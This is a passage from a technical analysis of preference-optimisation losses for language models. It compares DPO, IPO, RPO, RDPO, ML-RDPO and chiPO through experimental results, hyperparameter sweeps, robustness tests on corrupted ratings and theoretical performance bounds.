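| RPO, MMPO | cross-entropy between σ(ηG) and σ(βΔ) | sets the target, with a bounded slope |
| MaPPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta u-\beta Gv)$ | weights the rejected response |

All of these use only the difference between two ratings. NCA (noise contrastive alignment), another method from 2024, uses a reward for each response and keeps the likelihood of the chosen response from falling. Viano and colleagues doubt that preventing this fall is always desirable, since the chosen response may have a low rating.

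The abbreviations are easy to mix up. The "rDPO" in *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan) corrects for randomly flipped labels and uses no ratings. The "MMPO" in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (Najafi and Fyshe, 2026) also differs from the MMPO above.

### The main experiments

Viano and colleagues trained supervised fine-tuned versions of Zephyr-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and tested them on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard. Besides the methods above, they included SimPO, which drops the reference model and divides each log-probability by the length of the response. They did not include ODPO, which would have been the closest comparison for RDPO.

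The next table gives win rates against the starting model, averaged over the three models.

| Method | Information used | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | labels | 62.3 | 71.3 |
| IPO | labels | 58.3 | 75.7 |
| SimPO | labels | 52.3 | 63.6 |
| Distilled DPO | ratings | 62.2 | 73.9 |
| RPO | both | 61.9 | 68.6 |
| MaPPO | both | 63.5 | 76.1 |
| RIPO | both | 60.1 | 74.7 |
| ML-RDPO | both | 65.2 | 78.0 |
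| RDPO | both | 68.7 | 79.4 |

RDPO beat DPO by 6.4 and 8.1 points on the two benchmarks, and it beat MaPPO, the strongest of the earlier methods, by 5.2 and 3.3. Its results varied least from one starting model to another. Using ratings did not always help, since RPO scored below DPO on both benchmarks and RIPO scored below it on AlpacaEval.

A second comparison used GPT-4 as the opponent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 as the judge. On ArenaHard, RDPO came first with all three models. On AlpacaEval, ML-RDPO came first with Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B, RPO came first with Llama-3.1-8B, and RDPO came second or third each time.

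Viano and colleagues also compared the trained models head to head. RDPO had a high win rate against every other method on all three starting models. ML-RDPO generally did better still on Zephyr and Mistral but slightly worse on Llama, where IPO and RPO were also strong. Each pairing was judged twice, and the two win rates do not quite add up to 100%, so some of the differences come from the judge.

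The error bars on the GPT-4 comparison treat each prompt as an independent sample, so they reflect only the choice of prompts and not the variation between training runs with different random seeds. A lead of two or three points in a single contest is weak evidence, but a lead on ArenaHard with all three models is less likely to be due to chance.

### Tuning β₁ and 𝕍

RDPO and ML-RDPO each have one more hyperparameter than DPO. Viano and colleagues say they tuned these "rather easily". They tried five values of each on Zephyr-7B, with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, then reused the values with the best AlpacaEval scores for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

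The effect of a given $\beta_1$ or $\mathbb{V}$ depends on the scale of the ratings. UltraFeedback's overall scores run from 1 to 10, and the calculations below assume the losses use them unchanged. Dividing the scores by ten would have the same effect on RDPO as multiplying $\beta_1$ by ten. The results fit the unchanged scale better, because with scores divided by ten, $\beta_1=1$ and $\beta_1=1/10$ would both be close to plain DPO on typical pairs, and the difference between their results would be hard to explain.

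| RDPO, $\beta_1$ | Shift in Δ per rating point | Slope at Δ = 0, G = 1 | Slope at Δ = 0, G = 3 | Win rate (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.052 | −0.057 | 11.7 (1.1) |
| 1/10 | 10 | −0.073 | −0.095 | 23.4 (1.5) |
| 1/40 | 40 | −0.098 | −0.100 | 17.8 (1.4) |
| 1/100 | 100 | −0.100 | −0.100 | 16.0 (1.3) |
| 1/125 | 125 | −0.100 | −0.100 | 15.2 (1.3) |

The starting model scores 15.1 on the same test. The appendix lists that model as the opponent, but a model compared with itself would score about 50, so the opponent was presumably GPT-4, as in the main comparison.

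None of the other four values comes within five points of the best. Reducing $\beta_1$ fourfold, from 1/10 to 1/40, lowers the score by 5.6 points. Five runs were enough to find a good value, but the grid is too coarse to show how wide the good region around 1/10 is.

The columns of slopes suggest why very small values of $\beta_1$ did poorly. At $\beta_1=1/100$, pairs with gaps of 1 and 3 have practically the same slope until Δ approaches 100. The loss is then straight over most of the range that training reaches, like a hinge with a very large margin. Although this setting in theory reflects great trust in the ratings, in practice the size of a clear rating gap barely affects how hard the loss pushes a pair.

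The result at $\beta_1=1$ is more puzzling. The shift there is so small that RDPO should behave much like DPO, yet the run scored 3.4 points below the starting model. Either DPO does badly on Zephyr at β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, in which case the DPO baseline needed different settings, or this run scored low by chance. Repeated runs would show which explanation is right.

### ML-RDPO and Distilled DPO compared

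For ML-RDPO the best of the five values was $\mathbb{V}=1/100$. Consider a pair with a rating gap of 1 at the start of training, with β = 0.1. The slopes of the two terms in Δ are

$$-\beta\,\sigma(0)=-0.05\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\frac{\beta\,(G-0)}{\mathbb{V}}=-\frac{0.1\times1}{0.01}=-10.$$

The rating term's gradient is 200 times as large as the DPO term's. The two would be equal only at a rating gap of 0.005. The DPO term also barely moves the minimum for this pair, from Δ = 10 to Δ = 10.03.

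| ML-RDPO, $\mathbb{V}$ | Slope of the rating term, G = 1 | Best Δ, G = 1 | Win rate (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | 12.3 | 2.4 (0.5) |
| 1/10 | −1 | 10.3 | 17.7 (1.4) |
| 1/50 | −5 | 10.05 | 19.1 (1.4) |
| 1/100 | −10 | 10.03 | 23.5 (1.5) |
| 1/200 | −20 | 10.01 | 19.6 (1.4) |

At $\mathbb{V}=1/100$, the ML-RDPO loss is thus almost exactly the Distilled DPO loss multiplied by 50. Adam largely cancels a constant factor, so the two methods should train almost identically at the same learning rate. However, Viano and colleagues used 10⁻⁶ for ML-RDPO and lowered the rate to 10⁻⁷ for Distilled DPO "to obtain good results". ML-RDPO's average lead over Distilled DPO, 3.0 points on AlpacaEval and 4.1 on ArenaHard, could easily come from that tenfold difference. It is much less likely to come from ML-RDPO's extra term, which supplies half a percent of the initial gradient.

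This does not explain why ML-RDPO tolerated the higher learning rate. One possible explanation is gradient clipping. A loss 50 times as large has gradients 50 times as large, which exceed the clipping threshold far more often. Once most batches exceed it, a batch with a few extreme errors has no more influence than any other. Running Distilled DPO at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ with its loss multiplied by 50 would test this.

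Clipping might also account for some of the variation between the table's rows. The rating term dominates between $\mathbb{V}=1/10$ and 1/200 and the target hardly changes, so the sweep mostly changes the overall scale of the loss, yet scores range from 17.7 to 23.5. Part of that range may be noise, since the difference between the last two rows is only about twice its standard error. The collapse to 2.4% at $\mathbb{V}=1$ is a separate problem, because it is far below the starting model's 15.1%. The two terms have similar weight there and push in the same direction, and nothing in the shape of the loss would lead us to expect such a failure.

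The selected value is also implausible as a description of the ratings. A variance of 1/100 means a typical error of 0.1 points in the rating gap, but rounding each score to the nearest half point would by itself cause an error of about 0.2. $\mathbb{V}$ works here as a weight to tune, and its best value is weak evidence of how accurate GPT-4's scores are.

### Whether the baselines had equal tuning

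Among the baselines, Distilled DPO and IPO had their own settings. IPO's length correction divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens, so part of the increase in its β to 0.8 is only a change of units. This makes Δ a difference per token, and β = 0.8 sets its target at 0.625. For two responses of 100 tokens, that equals an unnormalised gap of 62.5, compared with IPO's target of 5 at β = 0.1 without normalisation. Keeping β = 0.1 after normalising would have raised the target to an unnormalised gap of 500, which training could hardly reach. The normalisation therefore required a larger β, so the increase need not mean that IPO is unusually sensitive.

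The lower learning rates used for IPO and Distilled DPO show that a smooth loss can need its own settings. But squared losses don't always need lower rates, since ML-RDPO at its best setting is almost purely a squared loss and ran at 10⁻⁶.

RPO appears to have been treated least favourably of the methods that combine labels and ratings. Its scale factor η, like $\beta/\beta_1$ in RDPO, sets the target gap in implicit reward per rating point. Viano and colleagues tried five values of $\beta_1$ but write RPO without η, which amounts to fixing it at 1. Sun and colleagues tuned both η and β. If RPO is as sensitive to η as RDPO is to $\beta_1$, trying five values of η could have changed its ranking.

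The comparison with DPO has a similar problem. If the ratings are accurate, RDPO at its chosen setting has the same target policy as DPO at β = 0.05, but the comparison used DPO at β = 0.1. A DPO run at β = 0.05 would separate the benefit of the ratings from that of a looser constraint.

The new methods had a further advantage on AlpacaEval with Zephyr, because the scores used to choose $\beta_1$ and $\mathbb{V}$ were also reported as results, and the best of five noisy scores tends to be too high. This bias cannot explain the ArenaHard wins on Llama and Mistral, where the settings came from another model and another benchmark. Those wins are the strongest evidence for RDPO at this scale, though they still compare one tuned method with several run at default settings.

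### Smaller models

The fairest comparison is on SmolLM2, a family of small open models, because Viano and colleagues retuned the baselines for these models. RDPO came third behind RPO and RIPO at 135 million parameters, was about equal to them at 360 million, and was clearly ahead of every other method at 1.7 billion. Against the starting model, RDPO won more than 90% of comparisons at all three sizes. ML-RDPO did less well than on the larger models but still beat DPO and Distilled DPO.

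With its own settings, RPO matched or beat RDPO at two of the three model sizes. RDPO remained ahead at 1.7 billion parameters, which suggests that its advantage does not come entirely from unequal tuning. For each method, Viano and colleagues report the training epoch with the highest win rate against the starting model, which again makes all the scores somewhat optimistic.

The best $\beta_1$ for SmolLM2-1.7B was 0.005, a twentieth of the value for Zephyr. Viano and colleagues infer that the right level of trust in the ratings depends on model size, which they find surprising because their theory leaves out optimisation. The shape of the loss suggests another possible explanation. At $\beta_1=0.005$ each rating point shifts the curve by 200, so the loss is practically a straight line for any pair with a clear rating gap. The small model may have done best when the gradient from every such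 pair stayed at full strength throughout training, regardless of how reliable the ratings were.

### Wrong and missing ratings

To test RDPO's robustness, Viano and colleagues trained models with it on ratings corrupted in two ways. For Llama-3.1-8B, they swapped the scores of the chosen and rejected responses in 0%, 10% or 30% of the pairs, leaving the labels unchanged. As the share of swaps rose, the win rate fell quickly with $\beta_1=1/40$ but hardly changed with $\beta_1=1/10$. They also added random noise of increasing variance to the scores for all three models. Both values of $\beta_1$ did about equally well when there was little noise, but $\beta_1=1/10$ did better when there was a lot.

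The formula explains the direction of the first result. A swap turns a rating gap of 1 into −1.

| Slope at Δ = 0 | Correct rating, G = 1 | Swapped rating, G = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| RDPO, $\beta_1=1/10$ | −0.073 | −0.027 |
| RDPO, $\beta_1=1/40$ | −0.098 | −0.002 |
| ML-RDPO, $\mathbb{V}=1/100$ | −10.05 | +9.95 |

At $\beta_1=1/10$ a swapped pair keeps over a third of its influence, while at $\beta_1=1/40$ it loses nearly all of it. A swap can't reverse the direction of an RDPO pair's gradient, because the slope is negative for every rating. Based on the formula alone, swapping 10% of the pairs at $\beta_1=1/40$ should do about as much harm as discarding 10% of the data, so the win rate falls further and more quickly than one would expect.

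ML-RDPO is far more sensitive to wrong ratings than RDPO. At $\mathbb{V}=1/100$, a swapped rating reverses the gradient on the pair at almost full strength, and the DPO term is too weak to counteract it. At Δ = 0, the preference label would outweigh the swapped rating only if $\mathbb{V}$ were above 2, but the run had already collapsed at $\mathbb{V}=1$. The corruption tests varied only $\beta_1$, so they support the robustness of RDPO but don't test that of ML-RDPO, which can be judged only from the theory.

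Real rating errors probably differ from these. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), which uses raw scores to sort pairs by difficulty, warns that scores from language models can be noisy or biased and that pairs with small margins are more likely to carry the wrong label. Swapping the scores of such a pair changes its rating gap only a little, for example from 0.5 to −0.5. The test by Viano and colleagues swaps scores at random, so it also affects pairs with large gaps and is in that respect harsher than ordinary noise. It does not cover systematic bias, such as a preference for long answers, which would shift many ratings in the same direction.

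To test missing ratings, Viano and colleagues trained ML-RDPO on Mistral-7B with ratings for only half of the data, and it still did better than DPO on the full set of labels. Given the slopes above, the unrated half probably contributed little. At $\mathbb{V}=1/100$, an unrated pair starts with a slope of −0.05, while a rated pair with a gap of 1 starts with a slope of about −10. The run was therefore close to Distilled DPO on the rated half, which is the baseline missing from the comparison. Their printed formula for separate datasets leaves out the factor $1/2\mathbb{V}$. If their code did the same, the rated pair's rating term would start at only −0.2, and the unrated pairs would count for considerably more.

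### A version of RDPO with kinks

The version of RDPO with kinks, mentioned earlier, adds a penalty that approximates a restriction in the proof. With $M$ for the width of the range of possible rewards, the penalty is

$$\lambda_1\max\Big(0,\;\Delta-\frac{G}{\beta_1}-M\Big)+\lambda_2\max\Big(0,\;-\Delta+\frac{G}{\beta_1}-M\Big),$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set its strength. Its two kinks are at $\Delta=G/\beta_1-M$ and $\Delta=G/\beta_1+M$. The proof restricts the quantity inside the logistic function, which is β times $\Delta-G/\beta_1$, so the printed penalty takes effect at smaller gaps than the proof requires.

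For a pair with G = 1, $\beta_1=1/10$ and, for illustration, M = 5, the kinks are at Δ = 5 and Δ = 15. The gap Δ starts below 5 and gets an extra upward push of $\lambda_2$ until it reaches 5. Between 5 and 15 it follows plain RDPO. Above 15 the penalty pushes the gap back down with a slope of $\lambda_1$, while the logistic term pushes it up with a slope of at most 0.038. If $\lambda_1$ is larger than 0.038, the loss is minimised at Δ = 15, whereas plain RDPO has no finite minimiser for such a pair.

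The penalty helped on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B but not on Zephyr-7B. Viano and colleagues call the differences unremarkable and treat the penalty as optional. The penalty added two kinks to the loss, one of them at the point where training stops moving a pair, and the models trained about as well as they did without it.

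## What the performance guarantees say, and how they depend on curvature

The kinked penalty in RDPO comes from a proof that works only if the gaps stay within a fixed range. Such proofs give a performance guarantee, which limits how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one. Viano and colleagues count these proofs among the strengths of their methods, and their other objection to RPO is that it lacks one. Smoothness requires that the loss's curvature never be too large, whereas these guarantees require that it never be too small, so a loss can easily meet one condition and fail the other.

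### What goes into a bound

Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true reward of the responses that a policy writes. The suboptimality of a trained policy $\hat\pi$ is the difference between its average reward and that of a better policy $\pi^*$. Most bounds in this literature have roughly the form

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;K(R)\,\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of preference pairs and δ is the probability that the bound fails. Four times as many pairs halve the bound.

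The policy class Π is the set of $|\Pi|$ policies that training could produce. A larger class makes it easier to fit the data by accident. For a network with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each, $\log|\Pi|$ is about 78 billion, far more than the number of pairs in any preference dataset. Finer ways of measuring a class give smaller numbers, but nobody uses these bounds to predict a real model's score. They are useful for comparing methods through the other two factors.

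$C$ measures how well the data cover the policy in question. Its usual name is the concentrability coefficient:

$$C^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

averaged over prompts, where $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the model that wrote the responses in the dataset. If the two policies are the same, $C^\pi=1$. If the data model gives a good answer 1% of the time and the new policy always gives it, $C^\pi=100$. Concentrability is never less than the exponential of the KL divergence, so a policy at a divergence of 5 from the data model has a coefficient of at least 148.

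Coverage matters because a loss has no influence on responses that never appear in the data. Calandriello and colleagues note that if some response has zero probability in the data, the DPO loss has minimisers other than the solution of the older reinforcement-learning pipeline. These can give that response any probability, however bad the response is.

Some bounds contain only $C^*$, the coefficient of the policy used for comparison. Others contain $C^{\max}$, the largest coefficient of any policy in the class, and requiring $C^{\max}$ to be small is a much stronger condition. For example, a flexible class includes a policy that always writes one particular text. If that text has log-probability −40 under the data model, the policy's coefficient is $e^{40}$, about 2 × 10¹⁷.

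The last factor, $K(R)$, depends on the reward range. True rewards lie between 0 and $R$, so the true reward gap lies between $-R$ and $R$. The curvature of the loss affects the guarantee through $K(R)$.

### From a small loss to a good policy

Agarwal and colleagues prove a bound that applies to several preference losses at once. They do not compare the trained policy with the one that raters would prefer to any rival, because earlier work had shown that minimising an offline loss cannot find that policy in general. Their benchmark, π*, is the policy that minimises the expected loss on every pair at the same time. They make five assumptions:

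- The log-ratio gap Δ stays between $-D$ and $D$ for every policy in the class, and all log-probabilities are bounded too.
- The class contains π*.
- The loss is proper, meaning that the best gap for a pair is a fixed function of the share of raters who prefer the first response.
- The data cover π*, in the sense that a policy's squared error in log-probability (after centring) is at most $C$ times as large on responses from π* as on the data.
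- The expected loss rises at least as fast as a parabola of curvature $c$ as the gaps move away from those of π*.

Now take any policy whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum. The theorem states that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)\big]\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{c}}+\sqrt{\frac{C\varepsilon}{c}}+\frac{e^{D}}{2}\cdot\frac{C\varepsilon}{c}.$$

The proof begins with the curvature. Because the loss rises at least quadratically, an excess loss of ε limits the mean squared error in the gap to 2ε/c. On a flat loss, a policy's gaps can be far from correct even when its loss is almost as low as that of π*. The coverage assumption then extends the error bound from the data to the responses that π* would write. The final step converts errors in log-probability into a KL divergence. Because probabilities must sum to one, this step involves an average of exponentials, and bounding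 that average produces the factor $e^D$.

The factor $e^D$ remains whichever loss is used, including the squared loss. The first assumption also makes $D$ very large for text. As stated, it requires every log-probability to be smaller than $D/4$ in magnitude, so a response with a log-probability of −40 needs $D\ge160$.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that losses with high curvature give better bounds. This is true of the loss's shape but not its overall scale, because multiplying a loss by 100 multiplies both $c$ and ε by 100 for the same policy, and the bound contains only their ratio. The relevant difference for the bound is therefore that IPO's curvature is the same at every gap, while DPO's fades.

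### Why the hinge loss does not qualify

Agarwal and colleagues list the logistic, squared and squared hinge losses as proper. The plain hinge is not on their list, and it does not meet the definition. The gap that minimises it is 1/β for a majority of any size, whether 51% or 99%. With an even split, every gap from −1/β to 1/β minimises it, so there is no single minimiser.

The hinge loss can also violate the second assumption. Suppose most raters prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C, but no preference is unanimous. The expected hinge loss on each pair is then smallest when the gap is 1/β. But gaps add, so if the gaps between A and B and between B and C are both 1/β, the gap between A and C is 2/β. No policy therefore minimises the expected loss on every pair, and the benchmark π* does not exist.

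The guarantee fails for the hinge loss because the hinge does not preserve the strength of the preference. The kink does little harm. When raters disagree, the expected hinge loss rises linearly on either side of the kink, which is steeper than any parabola close to the minimum, so a small excess loss determines the gap quite precisely. The squared hinge does preserve the strength of the preference, but it is also flat beyond its margin and has the required curvature only below it.

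### Where DPO's exponential factor comes from

The curvature of the logistic loss with respect to the implicit reward gap is σ(βΔ)σ(−βΔ). It is largest when the gap is zero and smallest at the ends of the gap's range, where it equals σ(R)σ(−R).

| Range of the implicit reward gap | Smallest curvature | Largest curvature | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.197 | 0.25 | 1.3 |
| −5 to 5 | 0.0066 | 0.25 | 38 |
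| −10 to 10 | 0.000045 | 0.25 | 5,500 |

The largest curvature determines DPO's smoothness and is the same for every range $R$. The smallest curvature, $c$, falls roughly as $e^{-R}$. Because $c$ is in the denominator of the bound, the guarantee weakens by a factor of about $e^{R}$. For an excess loss of 0.01, the bound on the mean squared error in the implicit reward gap is 0.10 when $R=1$ and 3.0 when $R=5$.

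The shape of the logistic loss is only part of the cause, because binary labels themselves carry little information about large reward gaps. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response with a reward advantage of 5 loses about 6.7 comparisons in 1,000, and one with an advantage of 6 loses about 2.5. Distinguishing the two requires enough labels to count these rare losses. The Fisher information that one label carries about a gap R is σ(R)σ(−R), which is also the curvature of the logistic loss. Estimating a gap near zero with a standard error of 0.5 therefore takes about 16 labels, while a gap near 5 takes about 600.

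Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, describe the exponential factor as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model and note that it appears in all prior work. Viano and colleagues more cautiously cite a conjecture that it is unavoidable with a fixed dataset. They also cite a method that moves it into a less important term of the bound by generating new responses during training.

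### Why the squared loss is not a free improvement

The squared loss has constant curvature, but the exponential factor reappears when its targets are converted to rewards. The gap that minimises this loss is proportional to 2p − 1, where $p$ is the share of raters who prefer the first response, and not to the log-odds. If the target is scaled to 1 for a unanimous pair, a Bradley-Terry reward gap of 5 gives a target of 0.987 and a gap of 6 gives 0.995. The loss can give good estimates of these targets and still leave the rewards uncertain, because a tiny error in a target becomes a large error in the reward.

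To avoid the conversion, one can assume that the targets are the rewards. That is a different model of preferences, in which

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big).$$

Suppose 80% of raters prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that 94% will prefer A to C. The linear model predicts 110%, so no policy can fit all three pairs. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the linear model is less realistic. Their theorem also measures each loss against its own benchmark, so the bounds for DPO and IPO are generally distances to two different policies. A smaller bound for IPO therefore does not establish that its policy earns more reward.

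### The summarisation experiment

Agarwal and colleagues compared the logistic loss with a squared loss, (βΔ − 1)², on Reddit summaries, using a T5 model with 770 million parameters and human preference labels. They trained with each loss both with and without dividing the model's probabilities by the reference model's. Every run lasted 20,000 steps with 32 pairs per batch and included a small extra KL penalty. They tried β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The logistic loss did best at 0.1. The squared loss did about equally well at all three, so they reported its results at β = 0.5. Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared the trained models' summaries with the starting model's, under instructions to prefer very short, high-quality ones.

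At first, both losses improved the summaries at a similar rate. The logistic runs peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while the squared runs stayed near their peak. The likelihoods of both responses fell under both losses, but far more steeply under the logistic one. The next table gives the average gap in the last batch and the curvature at that gap.

| Loss | Reference model | Average gap Δ | Curvature |
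|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | yes | 73.2 | 0.00066 |
| Logistic | no | 72.9 | 0.00068 |
| Squared | yes | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Squared | no | 4.9 | 2.0 |

The curvatures match the formulas when measured with respect to βΔ. At β = 0.1, a gap of 73.2 is an implicit reward gap of 7.32, where the logistic curvature is 0.00066. The theorem uses curvature with respect to Δ, which adds a factor of β² and gives about 0.0000066 for the logistic loss and 0.5 for the squared loss. The two runs differ even more in $e^D$, which is at least 6 × 10³¹ for the logistic run and about 100 for the squared run if the average gap stands in for the maximum. The bound for the logistic loss is therefore too loose to rule out any outcome.

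The experiment agrees with the theory, but it cannot isolate the effect of curvature. The squared loss at β = 0.5 also has a finite target of Δ = 2 and pulls back any pair that overshoots it, whereas the logistic loss keeps widening the gap on every pair with a single label. The finite target alone could explain why the squared runs stayed stable. In the RPO experiments by Sun and colleagues, both distances had finite targets, and the squared distance, despite its constant curvature, did worse than the KL divergence. Tang and colleagues, who also trained T5 models on summaries, found that the losses reached similar peaks once each had its own β. These results suggest that IPO's advantage in this experiment comes mainly after the peak, and that it would be much smaller over a DPO run stopped early.

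Dividing by the reference model gave a small but consistent improvement under the squared loss. Under the logistic loss, the version with the reference model was clearly preferred only after about 5,000 steps, when both versions were already worse than at their peak.

### What ratings add to the bound

Ratings avoid the weakness of binary labels because a gap of 5 can be estimated as precisely as a gap of 0. If ratings have a variance of 1 around the true gap, four of them give a standard error of 0.5 at any gap. Matching that at a gap of 5 takes about 600 binary labels. The theorems for RDPO and ML-RDPO build on this advantage.

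Both theorems assume that the two responses in a pair are independent draws from the same data model, that true rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and that the policy class contains the optimal policy for any reward in that range. For comparison, Viano and colleagues give DPO a bound of order $\sqrt{C^{\max}\,E_{\text{DPO}}}$, where

$$E_{\text{DPO}}=k\,R^2e^{4R}\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

and $k$ is an unspecified constant. They define the rating error, $E_{\text{rating}}$, as the mean squared difference between the rating gap and the true reward gap on pairs from the data model.

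Theorem 4.3 covers RDPO, in which β₁ expresses distrust of the ratings. It restricts the policy class so that the quantity inside the logistic function stays between $-R$ and $R$, and sets

$$\beta_1=\beta\,\frac{E_{\text{rating}}}{E_{\text{DPO}}}.$$

With high probability, the suboptimality of the policy that minimises the RDPO loss is then at most of order

$$\sqrt{C^{\max}\,\min\{E_{\text{DPO}},\,E_{\text{rating}}\}}.$$

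RDPO's bound is better than DPO's when the ratings are accurate and no worse when they are poor. Viano and colleagues call these two properties acceleration and robustness. Robustness depends on the formula for β₁, which raises β₁ as the rating error grows and so turns RDPO back into DPO.

$E_{\text{DPO}}$ falls as the dataset grows but the rating error does not, so labels eventually give a smaller error than ratings of fixed quality. The theorem therefore implies that β₁ should rise in proportion to the number of pairs, which none of the experiments tested.

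The formula for β₁ shows which way to adjust it but doesn't give a usable value. The rating error is unknown, because measuring it requires the true rewards. Even with a guess, the result is far from the settings that work. For example, if $R=5$, β = 0.1, there are 100,000 pairs, the typical rating error is half a point, and $k$ and the logarithm are set to 1, then $E_{\text{DPO}}$ is about 121,000 and β₁ is about 2 × 10⁻⁷, while the best value in the main experiments was 0.1. With perfect ratings, the formula gives β₁ = 0, where the RDPO loss is undefined.

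The parameter β₁ also changes how suboptimality is measured. Theorem 4.3 measures it as reward minus a KL penalty, but the penalty's weight is ββ₁/(β + β₁) instead of β. The bounds for DPO and RDPO at the same β therefore apply to different quantities.

### The exponential improvement for ML-RDPO

Theorem 4.4 makes stronger assumptions about the ratings, namely the two behind the ML-RDPO loss: normally distributed rating gaps with variance $\mathbb{V}$, and independence between rating gap and label. The theorem also restricts the implicit reward gap to the range from $-R$ to $R$. Up to logarithmic factors, the suboptimality is then at most of order

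$$\sqrt{\frac{C^{\max}\,\min\{e^{R}R^2,\;R^2+\mathbb{V}\}\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

This time the rating noise averages out as $n$ grows, unlike in Theorem 4.3, where a rating error can be a consistent bias that more data would not remove.

At $R=5$ and $\mathbb{V}=1$, the label term is $e^5\times25\approx3{,}710$ and the rating term is 26. With ratings, the bound is about 12 times smaller for the same amount of data, or the same size with 1/143 of the data. Viano and colleagues call this an exponential improvement because the rating term grows only as $R^2$, without the label term's factor of $e^R$.

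The size of the improvement depends on an exponent that the paper does not use consistently. Theorem 4.4 has $e^{R}$ in the label term, but the DPO error behind Theorem 4.3 has $e^{4R}$, which raises that term from 3,710 to about 12 billion. With the other factors set to 1, the DPO bound falls below the full reward range of 5 after about 150 pairs with $e^{R}$ and 485 million with $e^{4R}$. Part of the difference may come from the method of proof. Converting a squared error in probability into a squared error in the reward gap introduces a factor of about $e^{2R}$ if gaps reach $R$, and about $e^{4R}$ if the proof allows them to reach $2R$. For the larger factor, Viano and colleagues cite a theorem by Huang and colleagues about a different algorithm, which does clip gaps at $2R$.

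Even the smaller exponent makes labels look worse than they are in practice, since DPO trains useful models from labels alone. At $R=5$, the label term would be the smaller of the two only if $\mathbb{V}$ exceeded about 3,700, which corresponds to a typical rating error of 61 points when true gaps never exceed 5.

Viano and colleagues state that their proof also gives Distilled DPO, which uses only ratings, a bound with the same $R^2+\mathbb{V}$. The theory therefore gives no reason to prefer ML-RDPO over Distilled DPO when ratings are reasonably precise. This fits the slopes in the experiments, where the label term supplied only half a percent of ML-RDPO's initial gradient.

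### Could RPO have a guarantee?

No theorem has been published for RPO, but one may be possible. In NVIDIA's version, the loss has the same curvature as DPO's in the implicit reward gap, and with exact ratings and η = 1 its minimum is at the true reward gap. An argument like that of Agarwal and colleagues should then apply to RPO, with the same exponential factor.

Noisy ratings bias RPO because it passes them through σ before averaging. Suppose the true gap is 5 and the ratings are 3 and 7 equally often. A squared loss averages them to 5. RPO averages σ(3) and σ(7) to 0.976, which corresponds to a gap of only 3.7. More data would not correct this bias, because it comes from applying a curved function to noisy numbers. It would therefore give ML-RDPO and Distilled DPO a theoretical advantage over RPO, even though all three losses are smooth.

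### Asking for less coverage

The bounds for DPO, RDPO and ML-RDPO all contain $C^{\max}$. Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is the weak point, because it barely increases when the policy changes in ways that damage coverage. Suppose a policy shifts 1% of its probability to a response that had a probability of one in a million under the reference model. The KL divergence is only about 0.08, but concentrability rises from 1 to about 101. If a few misleading labels favour that response, the KL penalty does little to prevent the shift.

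The χ² divergence fully reflects such a move, since $C^{\pi}$ equals 1 plus twice the divergence when the reference model also generated the data. Penalising the divergence therefore directly penalises poor coverage. The algorithm, χPO, adds this penalty to the KL penalty and repeats the DPO derivation. The KL penalty is still needed because, with the χ² penalty alone, the best policy can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the step that recovers rewards from probabilities then fails.

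The result is a one-line change to DPO. With ρ for the ratio of a response's probability to its reference probability, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}\big[\beta\phi(\rho_w)-\beta\phi(\rho_l)\big]\Big),\qquad\phi(\rho)=\rho+\log\rho,$$

where clipping limits the bracket to the range from $-2R$ to $2R$. DPO uses log ρ alone. For a chosen response that has become 20 times as likely while the rejected one has not changed, the bracket at β = 0.1 is 0.3 under DPO and 2.2 under χPO. The logistic slope therefore fades much sooner. At the optimum with $R=5$, no response can become more than about 51 times as likely as before, up to a constant factor. Under the KL penalty alone, the limit is $e^{50}$.

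The bound for χPO contains $C^*$ in place of $C^{\max}$, so the trained policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover, even if the data leave most of the policy class uncovered. Huang and colleagues also prove that a simpler remedy, adding a supervised likelihood term to DPO, cannot give this guarantee for general policy classes. The factor $e^{2R}$ in front of the square root remains, because χPO still learns from binary labels.

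χPO does not make β any easier to choose. The best value depends on the coverage of the comparison policy, which is unknown, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to select it from data. A default value that ignores coverage replaces $\sqrt{C^*}$ in the bound with $C^*$. For a coefficient of 100, that makes the bound ten times larger.

Clipping makes the χPO loss non-smooth, with a kink at each end of the range and flat regions beyond them. The loss still has a stronger coverage guarantee than the smooth DPO loss. However, the flat regions could hinder training, because a pair with a bracket below $-2R$ gets no gradient to correct it.

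Viano and colleagues prove versions of their theorems with $C^*$ by adding a χ² penalty, but they found that the penalty could make training numerically unstable. This may be because the slope of φ with respect to log ρ is ρ + 1, compared with 1 in DPO. If a response's log-probability rises by 10, the slope is about 22,000, and in a long response small changes in each token's probability can add up to such a rise.

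### Statistical and optimisation guarantees

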